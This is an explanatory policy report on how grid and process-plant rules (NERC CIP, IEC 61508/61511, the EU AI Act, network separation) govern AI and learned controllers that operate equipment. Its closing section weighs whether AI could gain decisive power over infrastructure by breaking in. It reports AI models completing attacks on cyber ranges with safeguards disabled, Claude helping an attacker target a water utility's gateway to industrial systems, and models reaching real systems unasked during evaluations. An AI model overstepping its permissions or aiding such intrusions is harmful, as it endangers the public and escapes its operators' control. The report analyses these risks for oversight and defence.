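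Alrich opposes rewriting the access rules so that an AI agent could qualify as a trained employee with a clean background check does. The question of whether an agent qualifies arises mainly for those that log in and work through the operator's screens as a person would. A learned controller built into the energy management system (EMS) would count as part of the system, like the software for automatic generation control, which does not undergo background checks.

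Alrich argues more broadly that language models should never control grid equipment, because nobody can establish beforehand that an agent won't disconnect a line in response to an emergency that doesn't exist, and no supplier can fix such a fault for good. The first reason requires 100% certainty, which is too much to ask because conventional protection doesn't provide it either. In NERC's statistics, several percent of protection-system operations each year are mistakes. The second reason is stronger, because engineers can usually trace a relay's mistake to a wrong setting or a broken part and correct it, while a supplier may only be able to make a language model's mistake less likely. Both reasons apply less well to a small model with a few inputs and a fixed set of permitted actions.

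### The same model in different jobs

Suppose a transmission company has a learned model that predicts overloads and chooses which breakers to open to relieve them. What CIP requires depends on how the company uses it:

| Use | Does it pass the 15-minute test? | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Report for next-day planning | No | Few duties beyond protecting sensitive grid data |
| Live advice to an operator | Disputable | The company must decide and defend its choice to auditors |
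| Breaker commands from a high-impact control centre | Yes | The full set of CIP duties |
| Breaker commands within one low-impact substation | Yes | The short list of duties |

Even a very bad recommendation in the model's report triggers no reliability requirements, because planners have all evening to reject it. Once the model sends commands from the main control centre, the server it runs on becomes part of a high-impact system. The company must then vet and train the people who maintain the server, include the vendor in its supply-chain plan and test updates before installing them. The reliability coordinator may also need to review the setup as a remedial action scheme.

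Model updates could become the largest running cost. If the company retrains the model every night and each change takes four hours to authorise, test and document, that work takes 1,460 hours a year, most of one person's working time. With quarterly retraining, it would take 16 hours. The company might argue that new weights are data rather than software and so are exempt from this process, but an auditor could disagree, since the weights determine how the model behaves.

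This work would reveal little about whether the model opens the right breakers. CIP's change checks concern security, such as whether an update has opened a new network port, so a model that made bad decisions could pass them if its server was well protected.

Live advice is the hardest use to classify. Alrich argues that an authorised person can follow a language model's advice without a CIP problem, because the model has no effect of its own within 15 minutes. This is convincing if the operator decides independently. But alarm software doesn't move equipment either, and NERC's guidance on classifying systems includes EMS alarms among the functions to consider. If operators have five minutes to relieve an overload and usually do what the model suggests, a bad suggestion could lead them to open the wrong line well within 15 minutes, so a cautious company would treat the model as covered by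 the CIP standards.

The thresholds can also produce odd results. If a power station has two 800 MW units with separate control systems, each system can affect only 800 MW, so both are low impact. A single optimiser that adjusts both units can affect 1,600 MW and may move into the medium category. Two copies of the same model, one per unit, would stay in the low category, even though they could make the same mistake at the same time.

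Much of the newer equipment falls outside the stricter categories. NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026) finds that most operational technology (OT) on the bulk power system is now low impact or below the threshold for any category, and that the share with stronger protection is shrinking. It also lists electric car chargers and companies that aggregate small devices as growing risks outside CIP's enforceable minimum. These are some of the places where software already sends commands without approval.

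### What NERC and FERC have done about AI

NERC isn't hostile to AI control. In its 2024 comments, it listed voltage control and load-frequency control among AI's possible uses, and suggested that AI could make protection settings adaptive so that people wouldn't have to change them. But the comments are weak evidence of a considered policy, because NERC called its view preliminary and, in a footnote, credited part of the list to an online slide deck and AI-generated material.

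Since then, federal regulators have written binding rules mainly for AI's electricity use. In July 2026, FERC told NERC to draft mandatory standards for data centres and similar loads (Patel (2026), *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). The draft covers computing sites of 50 MW or more that connect at 100 kV or above (Walton (2026), *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). The requirements would be the same whether a site trains grid controllers or mines bitcoin. NERC sent its proposal to FERC in November (Patel (2026), *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

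The CIP revisions of 2026 don't address AI control either. In *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026), FERC approved 11 standards that make it easier to run several virtual computers on one machine. The standards could help a company host a learned model beside its other software, but that wasn't their purpose.

NERC's draft *Reliability Standards Development Plan 2027-2029* (August 2026) lists AI tools as a focus for the next three years, along with computing loads and cloud technology. None of the 25 projects it reviews is about AI control of equipment. NERC is postponing ten-year reviews of seven older standards, including those on operator training and how operators give spoken commands, partly because nobody has reported problems with them.

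A binding rule on AI control is probably years away. NERC's new process for starting projects won't be fully in place until late 2027. The virtualisation standards went to FERC in July 2024 and take effect on 1 April 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). If NERC started drafting an AI standard in late 2027 and finished in two years, and approval and phase-in took as long as for the virtualisation standards, the AI standard would take effect around 2033.

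### Functional safety

Process plants outside the grid have no equivalent of CIP, but most follow two international standards on functional safety, meaning the protection that depends on equipment responding correctly to danger. IEC 61508 is the general standard, and IEC 61511 applies it to the process industries. Neither is itself a law, but regulators and courts often treat them as good practice, so a company that ignored them would have to justify that after an accident.

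The standards rate each safety function by its safety integrity level (SIL):

| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour, if it acts continuously |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ |

To choose a level, engineers divide the accident rate they can accept by the rate at which the danger arises. Suppose the controls on a furnace go dangerously wrong once in ten years, and the company will accept one explosion in 20,000 years. The shutdown system may then fail at most once in every 2,000 times it is needed:

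(1/20,000) ÷ (1/10) = 1/2,000

That calls for SIL 3.

A learned model inside the shutdown system would have to meet this figure. Engineers need about 3,000 tests without a failure to show by testing alone, at 95% confidence, that a system fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, the minimum for SIL 3. These tests count only if they resemble real emergencies. A simulator can run 3,000 of them in an afternoon, but few plants have had enough emergencies to check how realistic the simulated ones are.

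Engineers test conventional software, but they also write down each requirement, trace it to the lines of code that fulfil it and have someone else review them. A neural network has no line of code for "close the fuel valve above 400 °C", because its behaviour comes from thousands of weights that mean little individually. The software part of IEC 61508 also advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. The advice covers only this technique, and a company can depart from it with a written justification.

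ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 international technical report, tries to accommodate learned components. It sorts AI into technology that existing safety standards can handle, technology that needs extra methods, and technology for which no adequate method is known. It also separates AI that performs a safety function from AI that affects safety only indirectly. The report sets no requirements, but ISO and IEC committees have been drafting a follow-up specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

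The learned controller at ENEOS is outside the safety system, so it doesn't need a safety integrity level (SIL). This is the main reason functional safety rules haven't prevented learned controllers from moving valves. IEC 61511 assumes that ordinary controls will fail. Unless a company builds those controls to the safety standard, it can't claim that they have fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or about 11 years.

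Even so, an unreliable controller can increase the demands on other safeguards. If a learned controller drove the furnace into danger once a year instead of once every ten years, the shutdown system would have to fail no more than once in 20,000 demands. This would require SIL 4, which designers should avoid where possible under IEC 61511. The company would need another layer of protection or a narrower operating envelope.

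The company could instead try to show that the learned controller is no worse than the old one. To support a rate of no more than one dangerous failure in ten years, again at 95% confidence, it would need about 30 years of operation without a dangerous failure. ENEOS has a little over four years of operation. Thirty similar plants could provide the evidence in a year, but only if they all ran the same version of the controller.

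### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including its use as a safety component in supplying electricity, gas, heating or water. The Act imposes duties on the companies that supply and use these systems. AI suppliers must manage risks, keep technical records and show that the system is accurate and robust. Companies that break these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

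The Act doesn't make clear which control software counts as a safety component. Its definition includes components whose failure would endanger people or property, which would seem to cover a learned controller that could overload a transformer. But the preamble describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect it and aren't necessary for it to function, and gives water pressure monitors as an example. On that reading, a model that shuts a pump when the pressure rises too far is high-risk, while one that runs the pumps all day may not be, even though it has far more control authority.

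The human-oversight duty is also modest. People must be able to understand a high-risk system's limits, ignore or override its output, and stop it. They must also be aware of automation bias, but they don't have to approve each action. The gas pipeline controller described earlier could meet most of these requirements with a good display and an off switch, and the supplier wouldn't be in breach if an operator never used the switch.

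This category mostly excludes chemical plants and refineries because it covers utility supply, not industry in general. A learned component could still be high-risk if it were a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as pressure equipment.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as energy supply and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026). Systems in service before the duties begin generally stay exempt until their design changes significantly, so a utility that wanted to avoid the Act would have a reason to install its controller early and avoid significant design changes afterward.

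### Advice without force

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners comes closest to a general position on AI control. It advises companies to limit active AI control of operational technology (OT) without a human in the loop, and says language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions. It also advises companies to set thresholds for returning to conventional control and to log an AI system's actions under an identity separate from any human user's.

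The word "limit" allows exceptions, and another part of the guidance discusses what to do when AI is actively changing control logic. ENEOS already has several of the safeguards the guidance recommends, including a conventional fallback and independent safety systems.

CISA gives two reasons for the limit, safety and latency. Safety is a good reason to involve a person, but latency is an odd one because a person makes the loop slower. If a model takes three seconds to answer and the process needs a correction every half second, adding an operator won't help, and the company should use a conventional controller.

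The document states that all of this is voluntary. It could still matter after an accident, when a lawyer might ask why the company ignored advice from nine government agencies. CISA also concedes that existing international AI standards mostly suit office systems, so a company that wants to follow the advice has little detailed help.

### Are rules the main brake?

Some people in the power industry blame regulation for slowing the adoption of new technology. In a white paper on field-testing new technologies, NERC itself lists the reliability standards among the challenges utilities face and notes the substantial risk of penalties. Cloud services are the clearest example. Energy Central's *The power industry needs a new path to the cloud* describes three activities that are "effectively 'forbidden'" at high- and medium-impact sites, although no CIP requirement forbids them. If uncertainty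 about an audit can deter utilities from using ordinary cloud software, it can surely also deter them from letting a neural network open breakers.

The other view is that utilities would hold back anyway, because the likely gains are small next to the possible losses. Suppose a learned voltage controller runs on a grid with an average load of 10,000 MW, of which 200 MW is lost as heat in the lines. If it cuts those losses by 2%, it saves 4 MW, worth about $1.4 million a year at $40 per megawatt-hour. That benefit would be canceled if the controller caused a $1 billion blackout about once every 700 years, and no trial could rule out a risk that small.

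The company's own incentives are usually weaker still. Under American utility regulation, savings on fuel and line losses mostly go to customers through lower bills, while the managers who approved the controller would answer for a blackout. This also results from rules, but they are rules about prices, so relaxing the CIP standards wouldn't change it.

Liability also makes utilities cautious, though more about some decisions than others. Many American states limit what customers can claim for an ordinary power cut, but liability for fires can be far greater. The Californian utility PG&E filed for bankruptcy in 2019 facing claims of around $30 billion for wildfires that its lines had started. A utility might therefore let a learned controller manage voltage long before it let one decide whether to re-energise a line in dry grass.

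Learned control isn't common even where CIP doesn't apply, which suggests that CIP isn't the main obstacle. American water utilities, local distribution grids and chemical plants are all outside CIP, yet there are few published examples of learned controllers in them. Grid companies in Europe and China aren't subject to NERC's rules either, and no public account clearly shows one routinely running a transmission grid with a learned controller. These comparisons are imperfect, since water utilities are short of money and other countries have their own security rules, but they fit the second view better. That view also fits the decades-long use of neural networks to tune coal boilers, where the fuel savings were large and a bad setting usually only wasted some of them.

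A better test would compare American power stations just below and just above the 1,500 MW threshold. If compliance deters owners, learned controllers should be noticeably more common at 1,400 MW stations than at 1,600 MW stations. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

The two explanations also overlap, because utilities help write the rules. Industry members vote on NERC's draft standards, and more than 80% of first ballots have failed in recent years, according to NERC. A standard that allowed AI control would need votes from the same companies that are wary of it. But their caution may weaken. In *AI and Critical Infrastructure* (Energy Central, February 2025), Alrich expected "overwhelming pressure" on infrastructure companies to let AI make operational decisions.

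On present evidence, caution and weak incentives probably explain most of the delay in letting learned models operate grid equipment. The rules have more influence on the kind of model used than on the delay. CIP's change checks and the EU's exemption for existing systems both favour models that rarely change. A continually learning controller like the one at Drayton Valley would be poorly suited to a high-impact control centre, even if it performed better than a fixed one.

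## Network separation, remote access and cloud-hosted AI

A model in a distant data centre can move a valve only if some chain of connections carries its output to the valve's controller. Plant owners usually break that chain, often in several places. How well this works depends on what the remaining connections can carry and whether the owner knows about all of them.

### Zones, conduits and the buffer network

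IEC 62443, the main international series of standards on industrial cybersecurity, divides a site into zones and conduits. A zone is a group of equipment with the same security needs, and a conduit is a permitted path between zones. A refinery might put its safety system in one zone, its DCS in another and its office computers in a third. The owner decides what each conduit may carry and gives each zone a target security level, from 1 (protection against accidental misuse) to 4 (protection against skilled attackers with large resources).

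Zones don't have to match Purdue levels. Two pumps at the same level belong in different zones if a fault in one could release toxic gas and a fault in the other would only stop the lawn sprinklers.

Most designs add a buffer network called a demilitarised zone (DMZ) between the office and the plant, and no connection runs straight through it. For example, the plant's historian sends its readings to a second historian in the DMZ, and office staff query the copy. An intruder on the office network might reach the copy, but would have to get past another firewall to reach the plant.

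To work on the plant remotely, engineers log in to a jump host, a computer in the DMZ, and open a session on the plant's equipment from there. The jump host can require a second proof of identity and record the session, and staff can cut the session off. But it mainly controls who gets in, so an AI agent that logged in with an engineer's account could do anything the engineer could. CISA advises companies to send new AI connections through the existing DMZ or jump host, which at least avoids adding another way into the plant's network.

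### Data out and commands in

A one-way gateway, or data diode, is stricter than a firewall, whose rules an attacker can change after taking it over. The gateway has a light source on the plant side, a light detector on the outside, and an optical fibre between them. No software can make the detector emit light, so data cannot travel back into the plant through the gateway.

Ordinary network software relies on the receiver to acknowledge each message, which a one-way gateway makes impossible. A program on the plant side therefore supplies the acknowledgements itself and sends the data across without waiting for a reply. Another program outside rebuilds the database. Gateways often send data more than once because the plant side cannot detect when a message is lost.

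A cloud service can send commands to a plant even when the plant's firewall allows only outbound connections. The firewall blocks connections started from outside, but it lets in replies to connections started from inside, which is how a web browser receives pages. A program in the plant can ask a cloud server for a new setpoint every minute, and the reply can contain one. Suppliers often reassure customers that a cloud product needs only outbound connections, but this is much weaker protection than a one-way gateway.

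CISA encourages designs that push data out of the plant without giving the AI system persistent access into it. A firewall may allow a connection that the plant opens and leaves open all day, but such a connection hardly follows CISA's advice.

### Two routes from a cloud model to a boiler

Suppose a paper mill uses a cloud model to choose the steam pressure of a boiler. In the advice-only design, the model's output reaches the boiler through a person:

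1. The historian sends readings out through a one-way gateway. Staff can unplug the gateway, and the boiler keeps running.
2. An office server uploads the readings to the cloud. The IT department can block the upload.
3. The model recommends lowering the pressure from 42 to 40 bar, and a web page in the office displays the advice. The mill can close its account.
4. An operator compares the advice with the boiler's own instruments and can reject it.
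5. The operator types 40 into the DCS, which refuses any value outside a fixed range.
6. A PID loop lowers the pressure. The safety system can shut down the boiler if something goes wrong.

The model has no electronic path to the boiler. But if someone tampers with the model so that it recommends a bad pressure, the gateway won't block it, because the operator enters the number. The mill then depends on the operator's judgement and the limits in the distributed control system.

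The mill could instead install a local agent, a program inside the plant that fetches setpoints from the cloud:

1. The agent sends readings to the cloud over an outbound connection through the DMZ. Staff can block this at the firewall.
2. The model's reply contains the new setpoint, 40 bar. The mill can cancel the agent's credentials so that it gets no more replies.
3. The agent checks that the reply is genuine, recent and within limits, and discards it if not.
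4. The agent writes 40 to the DCS. The operator can prevent this by switching the setpoint to local control.
5. The PID loop and the safety system work as before.

Here the operator can stop a change but doesn't have to approve it, so the cloud model has control authority. The check that each reply is recent matters because a network failure might delay a setpoint calculated for Monday's load until Tuesday.

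If the supplier can update the agent over the same connection, anyone who controls the cloud service can remove the agent's own checks. The mill should therefore also enforce the limits in the DCS, where the supplier can't change them.

Google's data-centre cooling is an example of this second design. The 2018 version ran its model in the cloud, took a snapshot of the sensors every five minutes and sent actions back to the data centre, where the local control system verified them before applying them.

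### The CIP perimeter

On the North American grid, the NERC standard CIP-005 requires an electronic security perimeter around high- and medium-impact networked control systems. Traffic can cross the perimeter only at identified access points. Companies must record a reason for each kind of traffic they allow and block everything else by default. Anyone connecting from outside must go through an intermediate system, such as a jump host, with encryption and multi-factor authentication. Companies must also be able to see when a vendor is connected and end the connection.

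These rules treat people and software differently because the current definition of interactive remote access covers a person using remote-access software but excludes automatic communication between systems. An engineer who changes one setpoint from home must therefore pass multi-factor authentication, while a local agent that fetches a setpoint every minute doesn't have to. The company must still justify the agent's traffic and be able to disconnect a vendor's service. The distinction is practical, since a program can't answer a prompt on a phone, but the software may make far more changes than the engineer.

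Hosting the control system in the cloud is harder than fetching setpoints from there, because the CIP standards apply to devices that the company can identify. Folkerth (2026), in *Project 2023-09 Risk Management for Third-Party Cloud Services Drafting Team Update*, explains that cloud companies mostly sell services rather than devices. A provider may move a customer's program from one server to another within minutes. In "serverless" products, the customer has no particular server to list in its records. Network perimeters don't carry over well to the cloud either, because cloud security depends more on proving the identity of each user and program.

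Auditors also want evidence of compliance, and Energy Central's *NERC CIP*, by Alrich, raises the question of what evidence a cloud provider could give a utility. Many of the requirements apply to individual devices, so the provider would have to document the machines that ran the utility's software. A provider with many thousands of customers has little reason to do that for one of them.

ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that enforce NERC's standards, wrote in *CIP in the Cloud* (2022) that the standards ruled out cloud services for operational systems in all but the most limited cases. It also pointed out that some utilities can add the cost of their own computers to the rate base, the investment on which regulators let them earn a return, while cloud subscriptions count as operating expenses. A utility could therefore prefer its own servers even if the cloud were cheaper.

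Sending data out has become easier than hosting control systems outside. Since January 2024, companies have been able to use methods such as encryption to protect sensitive information about grid systems, according to ReliabilityFirst's *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026). That makes the advice-only design more practical. But Energy Central describes only modest cloud use for this information, mainly in one software application.

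The obstacles are much smaller for low-impact systems. Folkerth reports that some smaller companies already run generator control centres in the cloud, and that these centres are growing past 1,500 MW, the threshold for the medium-impact category. A control centre that has been in use for years could fall out of compliance when it crosses that threshold.

Other companies may have crossed the threshold without realising it. FERC's 2026 audits found affiliates and outside firms controlling several operators' generation from one point, according to Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings* (2026). That point met the medium-impact criteria overall, but each operator rated itself low impact. The year before, FERC's auditors had included the compliance risk of cloud services in their lessons, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks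 in FY2025* (2025).

### NERC's cloud project and FERC's 2026 orders

NERC is trying to write rules for cloud use through Project 2023-09. ISO New England, the renewable energy company EDF Renewables and a committee of grid operators requested the project in July 2023. The revised request, NERC's *Cyber Security* (2024), gives machine learning's need for scalable computing as one reason to act.

Folkerth, who is on the drafting team, writes that the team spent the first eight months of 2025 trying to fit cloud computing into the existing standards, then gave up because too many of them would have to change. The team is now writing a parallel "100-series" of standards. Companies could keep using the existing standards for systems with no cloud component, but would have to use the new standards for all other systems. The new standards would set security objectives and let each company write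 its own plan for meeting them.

NERC raised the project's priority to high in January 2026, and the team aimed for a first ballot in September. Instead, four drafts went out for informal comment from 8 July to 21 August. *NERC CIP 100 Series* (2026), by the training company HSI, reported in August that formal comments and balloting were likely later in the year and that companies had no obligations under the new series yet. According to Alrich's *Back to the “Definitions Wars”?*, the team plans about twelve standards in all.

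Companies that commented on the idea mostly liked it, though many worried about keeping two sets of rules indefinitely. Alrich is more pessimistic, and argued in January in *Waist deep in the Big Muddy* that the team was heading for a dead end. One reason for doubt is that the new series builds on a definition that, by Alrich's account, is worded almost exactly like the old one. If that wording is part of the problem, a new name won't solve it. The move to security objectives is a bigger change and could help even if the definition stays much the same.

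FERC's virtualisation order of March 2026 will mostly help companies that run virtual machines in their own data centres, because it does not explicitly address cloud deployment. Morgan Lewis' *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026) explains that the order revises the definitions of perimeters and access points, which had focused on physical devices, to suit shared and virtual computers. When FERC proposed the changes in 2025, it said they would protect "virtual and cloud-based technologies". GE Vernova asked FERC to address cloud deployment explicitly in the final order, but FERC declined because the subject was outside the scope of the proceeding.

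FERC also objected to a new exception for equipment that can't meet a requirement, such as a sealed device with few settings. NERC had proposed letting companies apply the exception themselves. FERC accepted this but ordered NERC to set clear criteria, collect reports of each use and send the commission yearly totals. Otherwise, the owner of an old controller could have skipped a security measure without regulators knowing.

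ReliabilityFirst lists the new perimeter standard as mandatory from 1 July 2028. That is three months later than the law firm Troutman said in the spring, apparently because the two-year wait starts when the order takes legal effect. Some companies may adopt the standard earlier. A separate rule for low-impact systems, which FERC (2026) approved at the same time, takes effect in July 2029. It requires those systems to authenticate remote users and protect login details in transit.

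The US Department of Energy (DOE) published a voluntary guide to cloud services for operational technology on 1 December 2026. According to Ampyx Cyber's *DOE Cloud Cybersecurity Profile* (2026), the 244-page guide covers both renting cloud computers to run one's own software and buying a finished service from a vendor. DOE asks companies to formally decide whether to proceed, and accepts that they may decide not to. The guide should help engineers ask vendors better questions, but DOE says in it that it isn't for regulatory use, so a utility can't rely on it to satisfy a CIP auditor.

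### Pipelines and zero trust

American pipelines have separate rules. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) began issuing security directives in 2021, after a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down its fuel line, and has renewed them since. Owners of pipelines that the TSA considers critical must divide their networks so that if intruders compromise either the office systems or the control system, the other can keep operating safely. They must also list every external connection to the control system and prevent unauthorised traffic between zones. Each company writes its own plan for doing this, and the TSA approves it.

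The TSA's pipeline directives allow a company to use a cloud optimiser. But if the optimiser's setpoints travel through the office network, the pipeline has to be able to run safely without them, so the company needs a local fallback. The company also has to include the optimiser's link in its list of connections. In November 2024 the TSA proposed replacing the directives with permanent rules.

Separation between zones doesn't protect a controller from something in its own zone. The Modbus protocol, for example, has no built-in way to check who sent a command, so a controller that uses it will carry out commands from any computer that can reach it. In April 2026, CISA published the guide *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology*. Under zero trust, the system checks the identity and permissions of a user or device each time it seeks access, even if it is already on the right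 network.

Identity checks are difficult to add to old equipment because many controllers can't perform them and owners can't easily replace those controllers. A common workaround is to put a newer device in front of the controller to do the checking. That device could let a local agent write to one setpoint and nothing else. It must keep working when the identity service is offline, because a plant must not lock out its operators during an emergency.

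### How isolated plants really are

Some important plants have an "air gap", meaning no connection to any outside network, and many nuclear plants use one-way gateways for their most important systems. But air gaps are less common than many people assume, because plants generally have good reasons to connect. Suppliers diagnose faults remotely, managers want production figures, and a water utility can't afford to send someone to every pumping station each time a setting needs changing.

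Several recent measurements show how common connections are:

| Who measured | What they found |
|---|---|
| Bitsight, 2025 | About 180,000 industrial devices reachable from the internet worldwide, up 12% during 2024 |
| Censys, April 2026 | About 5,200 exposed Rockwell Automation controllers and related devices, roughly three-quarters of them in the US |
| Dragos, 2025 | Insecure remote access at about 65% of the sites it assessed |
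| SANS Institute, 2025 | About half of reported incidents began with unauthorised external access |

The two counts come from internet scans, which can identify a device but usually not its purpose. Any one of the 5,200 Rockwell devices might run a town's water pumps or be on a training bench. Scans also miss any device behind a firewall or jump host, even if an outsider could reach it with a stolen password. Many of the Rockwell devices were on mobile-phone networks, which suggests owners had connected remote sites by cellular modem, outside the protected plant network.

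The Dragos figure has a different weakness, because companies that pay for a security assessment aren't a random sample. They may be more careful than average, or they may have called Dragos because they suspected a problem. An older Dragos figure is more relevant to whether owners are right to believe their plants are air-gapped. In 53% of its assessments for 2022, Dragos found external connections to the control network that the owner hadn't documented or wasn't controlling. Owners who don't know about such connections can sincerely describe their plants as isolated.

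In the SANS survey, only 13% of respondents had fully implemented advanced remote-access controls such as session recording. Without a recording, a company may be unable to tell whether a vendor, an employee or software changed a setting.

Exposure can be quick to fix once someone notices it. Censys found almost 400 operator screens for American water systems on the internet. Anyone with a browser could use 40 of them to control equipment without a password. Censys told the EPA and the software's supplier, and by May 2025 only about 6% of the screens could still be viewed or controlled without a login. Whoever connected the screens probably did so for convenience, without intending to give the public control of the pumps.

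It is therefore a poor default to assume that a plant is isolated from the internet. But most controllers don't appear in these scans, and a well-built one-way gateway blocks incoming commands however capable the model on the other side is, so it would also be wrong to conclude that any cloud model could reach any controller.

### Models that run on site

Cloud barriers matter less to the use of AI if the model can run inside the plant. Companies can download open-weight models, whose trained parameters their developers have published, and use them without an internet connection. The memory needed for the parameters is easy to estimate:

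memory in gigabytes ≈ billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with 30 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, needs about 15 GB of memory, which fits on one good graphics card. At the same precision, a model with a trillion parameters needs about 500 GB and a server with several specialised processors. A large utility could afford such a server, but a village waterworks couldn't. The small learned controllers that adjust valves need far less memory than either model, and several, such as the one in Drayton Valley, already run on site.

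A network barrier won't keep AI out of a plant whose owner wants it there. Ampyx Cyber reports that FERC's 2026 audits found AI tools increasingly embedded in networks subject to Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards. The auditors found that companies generally controlled the tools but handled the tools' access in different ways.

The barriers still limit who can change the model or send commands that appear to come from it. A bad update or stolen password at a cloud supplier could affect every plant the supplier serves within minutes. If each plant runs its own copy without a connection to the supplier, a bad update reaches a plant only when someone installs it, and staff can test it first. But the supplier then can't watch for faults or fix them quickly, and a site with few technical staff may run an outdated model for years.

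Moving a model inside the plant network can also remove a protection. In the advice-only design, the cloud model can't reach any controller. If the mill installs the same model on a server beside the DCS, the model may be able to reach every controller in that zone, even without an internet connection. The server needs its own zone, with a conduit that carries readings to the model. If the mill wants the model to have control authority, the conduit should let it write only to the setpoints the mill has chosen.

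## Whether sanctioned control matters if an AI could break in

Operating limits and approval rules apply to software that an owner has let in. An AI system that broke in, or a person who used one to break in, wouldn't need the owner's permission. This possibility threatens a reassuring argument:

1. AI systems hold little sanctioned authority over infrastructure.
2. Without sanctioned authority, they can't command the equipment.
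3. Without commanding equipment, they can't gain decisive power over people.

If all three premises are true, AI systems can't gain decisive power for now. Decisive power here means a lasting ability to get one's way against the organised resistance of governments and the public. Blacking out a city for an evening would do a lot of harm but wouldn't give an attacker that ability.

### Which systems hold the authority

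AI does seem to hold little sanctioned authority today, although owners don't always publicise the authority they grant, as with the neural networks on coal boilers. Owners have commercial reasons to grant more every year, so the premise could become false gradually, without any single large decision.

The premise looks stronger when we consider which systems have authority over equipment. The learned controller at ENEOS moves two valves on one column. It couldn't plot against a government, because its inputs and outputs concern only that column. Language models can make long plans, but in most published examples they only advise people or edit engineering files. Authority over equipment and the ability to plan therefore mostly belong to different systems. Tool interfaces that let a language model write to SCADA combine the two, so they deserve more attention than the small amount of equipment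 they control suggests.

### AI systems in cyber tests

The claim that an AI can't command equipment without permission is much harder to defend. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks that the models try to take over. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

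The same model failed on "Cooling Tower", which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the range, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. Both ranges were small networks with no defenders, and the model started with access to them.

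Three successes in ten would be plenty for an attacker who could keep trying. If each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in five is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. A real owner might notice a failed attempt and shut the attacker out, though. If that happens after half of the failures, the chance of ever succeeding is

0.3 ÷ (1 − 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 46%

Detection therefore helps a lot, even against an attacker who can repeat an attempt at almost no cost.

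AISI's hardest cyber range so far, Zero Energy, has stronger security than its earlier ranges and no planted way in. AISI reported on 1 December, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), that these two OpenAI models took over the range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Zorz, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026).

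Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. The computers had automated protection, but no person or AI responded to its alerts. A mistake in the network's configuration also let the models start from a better position than AISI intended. Zero Energy, despite its name, simulates the network of a research company, not a power plant. The test required the models to gain administrative control of some computers, not to operate equipment such as pumps.

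The test had no defenders, so it is a poor guide to what would happen at a large grid company, which has a security team watching for intruders. It is a better guide for the many small water utilities that have no such team. Safeguards would hinder a criminal who rents a model, but not a government that had stolen one or a model misbehaving inside a company that had switched the safeguards off.

Other tests also had mixed results. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models, concluded that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but the model's successes didn't extend to fully hardened targets. Astra had improved at finding and exploiting weaknesses, but it scored 52% on evading detection, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is good news for owners who monitor their networks.

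OpenAI said before Astra's release that it couldn't rule out the "Critical" level in its safety framework. A model reaches that level if, for instance, it can carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. Zero Energy provides evidence that the models can do something close to this, at least in simulation.

AI systems also have some knowledge of industrial equipment. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) reports that one ranked in the top ten of more than 1,000 teams at a 48-hour industrial security contest in 2025. The skills the paper discusses, such as analysing malware and network records, help defenders as much as attackers. A high rank in such a contest doesn't show that the system could run a plant.

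### Intrusions outside the laboratory

The best-documented AI-assisted intrusion at a utility took place in Monterrey, Mexico, in January 2026. An unknown attacker broke into the office network of the city's water and drainage utility and used Anthropic's Claude for most of the technical work. According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, Claude identified a server that connected the office network to the industrial systems, classed it as a valuable target and tried to break into it. The attempt failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control system.

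The attacker had shown no earlier interest in industrial equipment and little knowledge of it, but Claude supplied that knowledge within hours. Dragos saw no new industrial attack methods and says current models don't provide any. Dragos sells industrial security products and so benefits from warning about threats. That makes its report of no new methods more credible, but its advice to buy better monitoring deserves a little more caution.

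A model may also attack a real target when nobody has asked it to. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026. AISI investigated an incident of its own, in an exercise where seven models made 122 runs on two cyber ranges. These incidents show that withholding permission doesn't reliably stop a model from reaching real systems. However, the models were already working on an attack, so the incidents don't show that a model assigned to forecast demand would start one.

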